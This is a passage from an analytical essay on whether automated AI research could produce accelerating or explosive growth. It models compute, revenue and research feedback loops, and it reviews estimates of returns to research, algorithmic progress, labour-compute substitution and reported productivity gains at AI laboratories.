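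Let R be a developer's computing power, q the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and s the fraction of revenue that the developer spends on it. Suppose revenue is proportional to a power of R. With suitable units,

dR/dt = sqR^v

The exponent v is the percentage by which revenue rises when computing power rises by 1 percent. If s and q stay constant, the model is the usual growth equation with p = v.

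Altman's logarithmic relationship between intelligence and resources fits this model. Each additional point of intelligence takes ten times the resources, so what matters is whether it also brings in at least ten times the revenue. The table assumes that the first doubling of computing power takes a year.

| Revenue multiplies by, per point of intelligence | v | Each doubling of computing power compared with the last | Years for ten doublings |
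|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 |
| 10 | 1 | the same | 10 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 4.7 |

In the bottom row, the model reaches a singularity after about 5.3 years. So hyperbolic growth is possible even with logarithmic returns, but only if the value of intelligence rises steeply enough to make up for them.

If Altman's third observation is literally true, v eventually exceeds 1. When value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, each added point of intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the last, and that factor eventually passes ten. But he means value to society, and a developer can reinvest only what it earns. Altman suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely through the economy that people hardly think about transistor companies. If competition and falling prices pass most of the value on to customers,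 v can stay below 1 even while AI becomes enormously valuable.

A loop with v below 1 can still produce a lasting exponential, because chips get cheaper. Let q grow at the rate h. For computing power to grow at a constant rate g, both sides of the equation must grow at g. The right-hand side grows at h + vg, so

g = h/(1 − v)

The loop amplifies outside growth in computing power per dollar. Suppose a dollar buys 40 percent more computing power each year. If v = 0.5, g is twice h, and the developer's computing power nearly doubles every year. If v = 0.7, it roughly triples every year. If v = 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to q, which gives Kurzweil's double exponential. If v is above 1, the loop reaches a singularity even if chips never get cheaper.

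*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by You and colleagues that the stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. With the 40 percent improvement assumed here, a v of about 0.72 would be enough to sustain that growth. Computing power can therefore grow very fast even if the loop amplifies itself too weakly to accelerate. Showing that the loop is hyperbolic requires evidence that v exceeds 1, or that the doubling time is shrinking for some reason other than investors becoming more willing to spend.

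### Revenue and expectations

A developer can spend more than it earns (s above 1 in the equation) if investors expect it to earn much more later. Spending funded by revenue depends on what AI can already do, but spending funded by investors also depends on what they expect AI to do, and those expectations can change quickly.

Suppose investors will fund spending equal to the revenue they expect two years from now. If they expect revenue to triple each year, they will fund nine times current revenue. If they later expect it only to double each year, they will fund four times current revenue. Spending falls by more than half even though revenue is still growing quickly, and the slower growth in computing power may then help confirm the lower expectations.

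Expectations can also make the loop look stronger than it is. When v is below 1, the long-run growth rate h/(1 − v) does not depend on s. A permanently higher s gives the developer more computing power at every date, but growth eventually returns to the same rate. But while s is rising, computing power grows faster than revenue could sustain. A few years of rapid growth in the chip stock might therefore reflect either a strong loop or a weak loop combined with increasingly optimistic investors.

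The October 2025 Axios article *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the AI boom as a bet on exponential growth, backed by trillions of dollars. The bet could fail because revenue disappoints, engineers get stuck, or a war, a pandemic or political instability turns markets against it. The article adds that wider disillusionment with AI might follow if the most extravagant promises don't come true. Any of these events could slow the development of new systems without making existing ones less capable.

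Separating the two kinds of spending requires company accounts, and outsiders have only part of them. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of research computing costs that others derived from public filings, but these do not yet show how spending has changed over time. They ask laboratories to publish their total yearly R&D spending and an index of the prices they pay. The index is necessary because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries do not, so research effort doesn't rise in proportion to dollars spent.

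### Joining the research and economic loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic feedback in a model of an "innovation network". The technological feedback arises because research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run more experiments. The economic feedback arises because higher output funds more research. Automating research strengthens both, and growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if together they are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

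A network of two sectors shows what "together" means. Let A be the level of software and K the level of computing hardware, and suppose

dA/dt = A^0.5 K^b

dK/dt = K^0.5 A^b

Each sector alone has an exponent of 0.5, so its growth rate falls. The exponent b measures how much each sector helps the other grow. If both start at the same level, they stay equal, and each grows with exponent 0.5 + b. With b = 0.4 the exponent is 0.9, so the growth rate still falls. With b = 0.6 it is 1.1, and both sectors reach a singularity that neither could reach alone.

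For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues arrange all such exponents in a table, or matrix, whose entries show how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, growth accelerates by itself when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that summarises the strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. In the two-sector example, this eigenvalue is 0.5 + b.

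Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI and find that acceleration requires three contributions to add up to more than 1:

- the software loop
- the training compute and data that AI's earnings pay for
- the computing power for experiments and AI researchers that AI's earnings pay for

For example, suppose that AI that is 1 percent more capable makes algorithms improve 1.2 percent faster, that algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that past progress has no direct effect on the speed of further progress. The software loop then contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is too little for acceleration. Suppose also that earnings rise by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent of capability, and that capability rises by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent of training compute and data. Investment in training then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 1 percent more computing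 power for research makes algorithms improve 0.8 percent faster, investment in research adds another 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total is 1.05, just enough for acceleration. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two modest economic channels can produce acceleration when the software loop alone would not.

A company that spends its earnings on chips can run more experiments. This addresses the strongest objection to a software explosion, that extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. Earnings can therefore relieve the bottleneck assumed in fixed-compute models, but only as quickly as suppliers can deliver the chips.

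Earnings in this condition can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. A company's loop can start much sooner than the whole economy's, because a company can multiply its purchases many times before it noticeably affects the price of chips. Cunningham and colleagues think such loops are obviously at work already. They also warn that AI might improve mainly at narrow tasks such as optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at most work that customers pay for. The software loop could then accelerate while the economic loops contributed little.

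### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they assume full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

The 5 percent figure is strikingly low. It suggests that the loops can combine to produce accelerating growth before AI does most of an economy's work. But the simulation also assumes fully automated software research, which Lambert and other sceptics doubt. For anyone who shares that doubt, it gives no reason to expect an explosion soon.

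The six-year figure is also weak evidence about the strength of the feedback. In the basic growth equation, a quantity with p = 1.1 reaches infinity in six years if its initial growth rate would double it every five months. With p = 1.5, the initial rate need only double it every 25 months. Fast initial growth can therefore bring the date close even if the feedback loops are barely strong enough to make growth accelerate. Ord's analysis of generation times also shows that the singularity disappears if each round of improvement has some minimum length. Fabrication plants and power stations take years to build, so delays matter more here than in a loop that runs through software alone.

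The slower loops may nevertheless be more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could do so by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements, though the essay draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four researchers behind the network model. One likely reason for the order is that building a second copy of a factory doesn't require a new idea, so diminishing returns to research do less to slow chip production. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. If both are right, the loop most likely to accelerate would also give people the most time to notice it.

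### Investment as a choice

The simplest models assume that a fixed share of output goes into computing, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how much is invested. It combines a compute-based model of AI development, a framework for how AI automates tasks, and a model of economic growth in which expanding quickly carries extra costs. Users can change the assumptions and policies in an interactive version and see how investment, automation and output respond together. GATE covers the whole path of a transition, whereas the network model's main result is a condition for acceleration.

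Economists call the extra costs of rapid expansion adjustment costs. A company that wants to double its data centres within a year has to pay overtime, outbid rivals for equipment and accept mistakes that a slower schedule would avoid. Suppose that adding x times a company's existing capital in one year costs x + x², measured in units of that capital. Expanding by half (x = 0.5) costs 0.75, while tripling (x = 2) costs 6, which is eight times as much for four times the expansion.

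Such costs slow a hyperbola but do not necessarily prevent it. In this example, once growth is very fast, the rate of expansion rises only with the square root of revenue per unit of capital. This would lower a loop's growth exponent from 1.3 to about 1.15, which is still above 1. The singularity disappears only if the cost becomes a firm limit, such as a minimum time to build a factory.

### Automation that leaves some work to people

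A 2017 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones shows how machines can take over more and more work without growth accelerating. The economist Matt Clancy explains it in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose that inventing new technology requires many different tasks and nobody can skip any of them. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the people who used to do them can move to the other half, so twice as many people work on each remaining task and invention goes twice as fast.

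If innovation gets harder, so that each task needs 1 percent more labour every year, automating 1 percent of the tasks each year frees just enough people to compensate, and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thinks this resembles the twentieth century, when machines took over a great deal of human work and growth did not accelerate. In his account, explosive growth requires either much faster automation or the automation of every task.

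The result depends on whether machines each year take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks or 1 percent of the original list. The table shows how much automation speeds up invention in each case, before allowing for innovation getting harder.

| Years | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | 1% of the original list each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
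| 90 | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 99 | 2.7 times | 100 times |

The middle column is an exponential. The right-hand column is an exact hyperbola, which reaches infinity in year 100, when machines do every task. The two columns look almost the same for the first twenty years. Automating a fixed list of tasks at a steady rate is enough to produce accelerating growth.

Besiroglu doesn't think the remaining human tasks would hold growth back for long. If AI did 75 percent of tasks, he estimates that perhaps ten times as many digital workers would match the effect of doubling all human inputs, and an economy can build that many quickly because computing power rises with investment. If people also moved to the other 25 percent of tasks, automation might raise output tenfold or a hundredfold. He says the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade, a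 100-million-fold increase. These figures conflict, because doubling every six months for ten years gives about a millionfold increase, but either is far faster than a human workforce could grow.

Clancy answers that companies could always build more machines, and rising wages always gave them a reason to automate whatever work was left. Americans spent more on research as a result, yet growth in the United States stayed close to 2 percent a year. Besiroglu replies that older machines each replaced a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once. He puts the chance of explosive growth after such AI arrives at 65 percent, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent. Both define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for a decade or more.

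They disagree mainly about how quickly automation would spread. Besiroglu concedes that explosive growth most likely needs accelerating or complete automation, and Clancy accepts that full automation would create a feedback loop unlike anything in the historical record. Clancy's evidence is good for technologies that people have to adapt one task at a time, but much weaker for a technology that can do more kinds of tasks as companies spend more on it.

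### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a feedback loop had already begun. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) builds a growth model with a singularity, argues that the key question is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, and proposes tests based on economic data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the published version, reports that Nordhaus uses six tests and concludes that a singularity is not near, meaning not before 2100. One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and he found that it was slowing. Another is whether capital's share of income is approaching 100 percent.

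Capital here includes computers and the software that runs on them. Suppose labour stays fixed while capital grows, and each starts with half of all income. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, they are good substitutes, and if it is below 1, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

| Growth of capital | Output, elasticity 1.25 | Capital's share | Output, elasticity 0.8 | Capital's share |
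|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 61% | 2.7 times | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 96 times | 80% | 8.3 times | 15% |
| 1,000,000 times | 42,000 times | 94% | 14 times | 3% |

If machines substitute well for workers, output keeps rising and nearly all income goes to capital. If they substitute poorly, output can never exceed 16 times its starting level, and nearly all income goes to workers, the scarce input. A rising capital share is therefore a sign that machines are replacing labour rather than being limited by a shortage of it.

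Nordhaus was right to test growth rates and income shares as well as totals. In von Foerster's population forecast, the growth rate started to fall decades before total population dropped below the curve. But tests on the whole economy may not detect an acceleration early if it starts in a small sector. Suppose an AI sector makes up 0.1 percent of output and triples every year. It adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. For the first two years, ordinary fluctuations in the economy could hide its contribution. A negative result is good evidence against an economic singularity within a year or two, but much weaker evidence about what might happen over decades. Nordhaus also ran his tests before companies began spending heavily on today's language models.

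### Running up against world output

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the world economy forever, because eventually it would exceed everything the world produces. How soon this limit matters depends mostly on how quickly spending grows. The table shows how many years AI capital spending would take to reach a tenth of world output, for several starting shares. The growth rates are for spending as a share of world output.

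| Starting share of world output | 25% a year | 50% a year | 75% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.4 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 10.3 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 7.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Starting from 2026, spending reaches a tenth of world output before 2040 in every combination, and by about 2031 in those with growth of 75 percent or more. The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. At 75 percent a year, halving the starting share delays the date by only about fifteen months. Spending could exceed a tenth, but if it kept growing at 75 percent a year, it would equal all of world output about four years later.

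Growth in computing power would then have to slow sharply, unless chips improved much faster. If, as before, a dollar buys 40 percent more computing power each year, spending must grow about 2.4-fold annually for the chip stock to keep growing 3.3-fold. If spending instead levelled off as a share of world output and the world economy grew by 3 percent a year, computing power would grow by only about 44 percent a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 23. On Altman's logarithmic scale, the contribution of extra computing power would fall by more than two thirds.

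Electricity is a similar limit. If chips also did 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year, a 3.3-fold increase in computing power would still require about 2.4 times as much electricity each year, or more than 70 times as much after five years. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and overall economic growth as possible constraints on computing. They add that better algorithms have historically depended on continued growth in compute, so a slowdown in chips might slow software too. Axios also mentions a possible environmental limit, if data centres need more power and water than countries can support.

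AI could raise the ceiling by making the world economy grow faster, which is the economic loop in the model by Davidson and colleagues. But even if the economy grew 20 percent a year, which Clancy and Besiroglu call explosive, and spending stayed a constant share of output, computing power would grow by only about 68 percent a year. It would double every 16 months, less than half the recent pace.

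## Measuring how strongly AI speeds up AI research

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on quantities that the models don't specify, including how much progress a given amount of research produces, how much extra research better AI provides, and how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers have estimated most of these, but some estimates imply that progress will accelerate and others that it will slow.

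### Returns to research in industry and software

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research, is above 1. r appears to be far lower in the wider economy. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared research effort with results in industries from farming to semiconductors and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Their central estimate of r for the productivity of the whole US economy is about 0.32, which means research effort must grow almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity.

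Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and a statistical model that allows for random shocks gives about 0.25. But productivity and research effort rose so closely together that it is hard to tell from the data whether one affected the other. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that research had no effect at all (p = 0.13). The low value of r is therefore reliable only if one has other reasons to believe that more research raises productivity.

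An r of 0.3 would stop a pure software loop, but not necessarily a loop through the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues describe a simple growth model in which output pays for both capital and research. Growth in this model is hyperbolic if r plus the exponent on capital (the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent) exceeds 1. If machines could do all the work, the exponent would be close to 1, so almost any positive r would be enough for hyperbolic growth.

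Evidence from software is more relevant to the software loop. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues measure progress by how much computation newer versions save, and effort by how many tests the project's testing platform completes each day. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 is well within the uncertainty. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, but that shortcut is accurate only when effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time.

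For four other fields they had much less data.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

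All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Each row depends on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people who published papers in the field. The rate for SAT solvers is especially rough because it combines Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, with a remark in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

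Counting authors also leaves out the computing power they used. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, and an r of about 1.45 implies that the number of researchers doubled every 13 months. If total research effort, including experiments, doubled every six months, r would be only about 0.67, which implies a feedback loop that fizzles out rather than an explosive one.

### How fast algorithms improve

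To estimate r for language models, researchers need to know how quickly algorithms improve, measured by how much less computation they need each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 230 models, is the usual source for pretraining. It puts the gain at about threefold a year, and 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Estimates are higher for the whole process of building a model, including training after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and tenfold a year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

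Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure algorithmic progress. They can't observe it directly, so they estimate it as the improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain. Any error in the figures for computing power therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and reliable figures are scarce for models released since 2024.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions, and at first could account for very little of it. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components cut the necessary computation by less than half. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to transformers,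 reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and all the other improvements multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and 88 percent of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. With a very small computing budget, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law alone gives in ten years.

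The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same improved transformer design every year, each time with more computing power. The design seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when the baseline is an LSTM, although it hasn't changed, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

These findings count against a software loop on fixed chips. If most past gains needed growing amounts of compute, automated researchers without extra chips would improve algorithms more slowly than the historical rate suggests. They might also overlook the best ideas, because an invention that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small experiment. That weakens Eth and Davidson's reply to the compute bottleneck argument.

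Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at a fixed scale, because they expected their computing budgets to keep growing. On this reading, researchers short of chips would search for different improvements, and we can't tell from the historical record how many they would find. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Their accounting stops in that year, before developers began training models to reason at length.

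### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how much of each input the companies bought as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace one input with the other should buy much more of whichever gets cheaper.

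They reached opposite answers with two versions of the model. The first uses computing power itself as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments near the size of the leading models and gives −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

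The two versions conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In the first version, companies shifted spending from salaries to computing as it got cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. In the second, the leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

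The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had data on the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when research used a third as much as training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption in the version where that number is the key input. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

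Even if the elasticity is low, the possible speed-up is uncertain. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labour and compute are complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83, and finds that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.74, two standard errors above Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, and both inputs had equal weight, the maximum speed-up would be about sevenfold.

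### A calibration of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these estimates into a single test of whether the software loop is accelerating now:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each quantity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 percent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort (including experiments and AI labour) have both roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. The same method, dividing one growth rate by the other, gave a value nearly three times too high for Stockfish, so the estimate of 1 could easily be wrong.

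They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the ECI has no natural zero, they use e^ECI as the level of capability, so each extra point is a fixed percentage gain. Across models, a doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points, or a 6.5 percent rise in e^ECI for each 1 percent of extra compute. If more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute, capability also rises 6.5 percent for each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency.

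There is almost no evidence on how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be for the loop to accelerate. With the other two quantities at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so on this test the loop would accelerate if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than that amount.

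Recent gains seem to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey in the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain.

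Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the productivity of staff, who are just one input to research. If staff account for a third of research costs, and each input contributes in proportion to its cost, quadrupling staff productivity raises total research effort by only about 60 percent. The product is then about 0.19.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the result for other estimates of that rate, with research effort still growing threefold a year and the claimed productivity gain still fourfold.

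| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Product (above 1 means acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 3-fold (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

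The tenfold estimate implies that the loop is already accelerating. But that estimate is the most recent, and research effort may have been growing faster by then too. If effort was growing fivefold a year, the product would be about 0.8.

Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that research productivity is becoming more responsive to capability, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first ten points together made researchers only 20 percent more productive and the last six produced the rest of the gain, each of those six would have raised productivity by about 20 percent, which is above the threshold.

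Spending offers another way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. In a simple version of the model, this response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that compares the value of better AI with the value of more copies. Older estimates put the factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for the response to reach 0.15. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but without a starting figure, outsiders cannot tell whether it is now a tiny part of research compute or most of it.

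In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is some evidence that the software loop was too weak on its own up to mid-2026, but it can't support a confident forecast for the next few years.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The test treats capability as a single quantity, although AI is likely to help most with research whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. A new architecture is harder to check, because its benefits may appear only after an expensive training run.

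Uneven progress of this kind can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total computation falls by only about half. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs calculations at half a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

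*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction in a theoretical model. Better technology can let AI do more of its existing research tasks with the same computing power, or let it take over tasks that previously only humans could do. The tasks are complements, so more copies of an AI add less and less while some necessary tasks remain beyond it. Surveys of how much faster people work do not separate these two kinds of improvement.

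Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in algorithms but not in most paid work, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Broad abilities may need data that better algorithms cannot supply. They add that narrow progress might spread if, for example, an automated researcher found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### What workers and laboratories report

The broadest evidence on how much AI helps comes from people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their answers imply that they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. METR asked about value rather than time saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive data display that might have taken a week by hand. Counting the whole week as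 a gain would exaggerate the benefit, because the researcher would never have spent a week on it.

Controlled trials avoid relying on people's impressions but have had problems of their own. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that experienced developers in an early 2025 METR trial took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. In a follow-up with 57 developers, returning participants finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a slowdown.

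METR (2026) considers the follow-up "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some didn't submit tasks they wanted to use AI for, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. AI would probably have helped a lot with the missing tasks, so the trial may well understate the gain. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

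The laboratories have more direct knowledge of their own research, but they choose what to publish and define their figures in different ways.

| Company | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 4 times | Staff estimates of their own productivity gain |
| Anthropic | about 8 times | Growth in lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
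| Anthropic | 64% | How often Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions |
| OpenAI | 100 times | Six-month growth in the share of research compute used for internal coding |
| Google | 50% | Share of new code that AI generates |

None of these figures is the one required for the test. If coding takes 30 percent of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, so Anthropic's eightfold figure is compatible with the low end of METR's survey. OpenAI's figure measures an input, and AI might use a lot of computing power without producing much of value.

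The trend is more informative than the levels. Anthropic's 2025 models beat the human researchers half the time, while Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite this increase, the productivity estimates and OpenAI's spending as evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. Selective publication could exaggerate the trend, but for there to be no trend at all, several quite different measures would have to be wrong in the same direction.

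### AI attempting whole research projects

Models of a software explosion assume that AI research is fully automated, but most tests of AI research give an agent the much narrower task of improving a fixed score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credits for experiments and full web access to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

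The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half the money available for the model. In dozens of reviews, AI reviewers judged the papers not good enough and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, had similar results.

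AI systems have looked better when judged by peer review. The AI Scientist-v2, an AI system, wrote a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and that reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

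The new design also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on that question, and Kirgis and colleagues did not test how well a human would have done in six days. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The results are good evidence that the leading agents of mid-2026 could not reliably replace an AI researcher, but they provide little evidence of how much those agents helped researchers who supplied the judgement themselves. The test for acceleration depends on that help and does not require full automation.

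### Experiments and disclosures that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would now teach us more than further analysis of existing data. To find out whether labour can replace computing power, a laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would still be opinions, but they would concern projects the managers know well.

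A trial could also measure how research effort responds to capability by giving some teams an older model and others a newer one. The two models would have to be far apart in capability. In METR's follow-up trial, the range of uncertainty for returning developers was 47 percentage points wide, so a trial of that size would easily miss a 15 percent difference between models one ECI point apart. For models eight points apart, the threshold corresponds to a more than threefold difference, which should be much easier to detect.

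Other gaps could be filled if companies disclosed data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for their total research spending, its split between staff, experiments and AI labour, and the training compute of models released since 2024. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures for companies to track, including how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to computing instead of people. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, and that governments might publish only industry totals. The share of research spending that goes on running AI would be especially useful, because outsiders have no figure for it and a rise from 1 to 10 percent would have very different implications from a rise from 1 to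 50 percent.

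## Observed AI progress: steady doubling or shrinking doubling times

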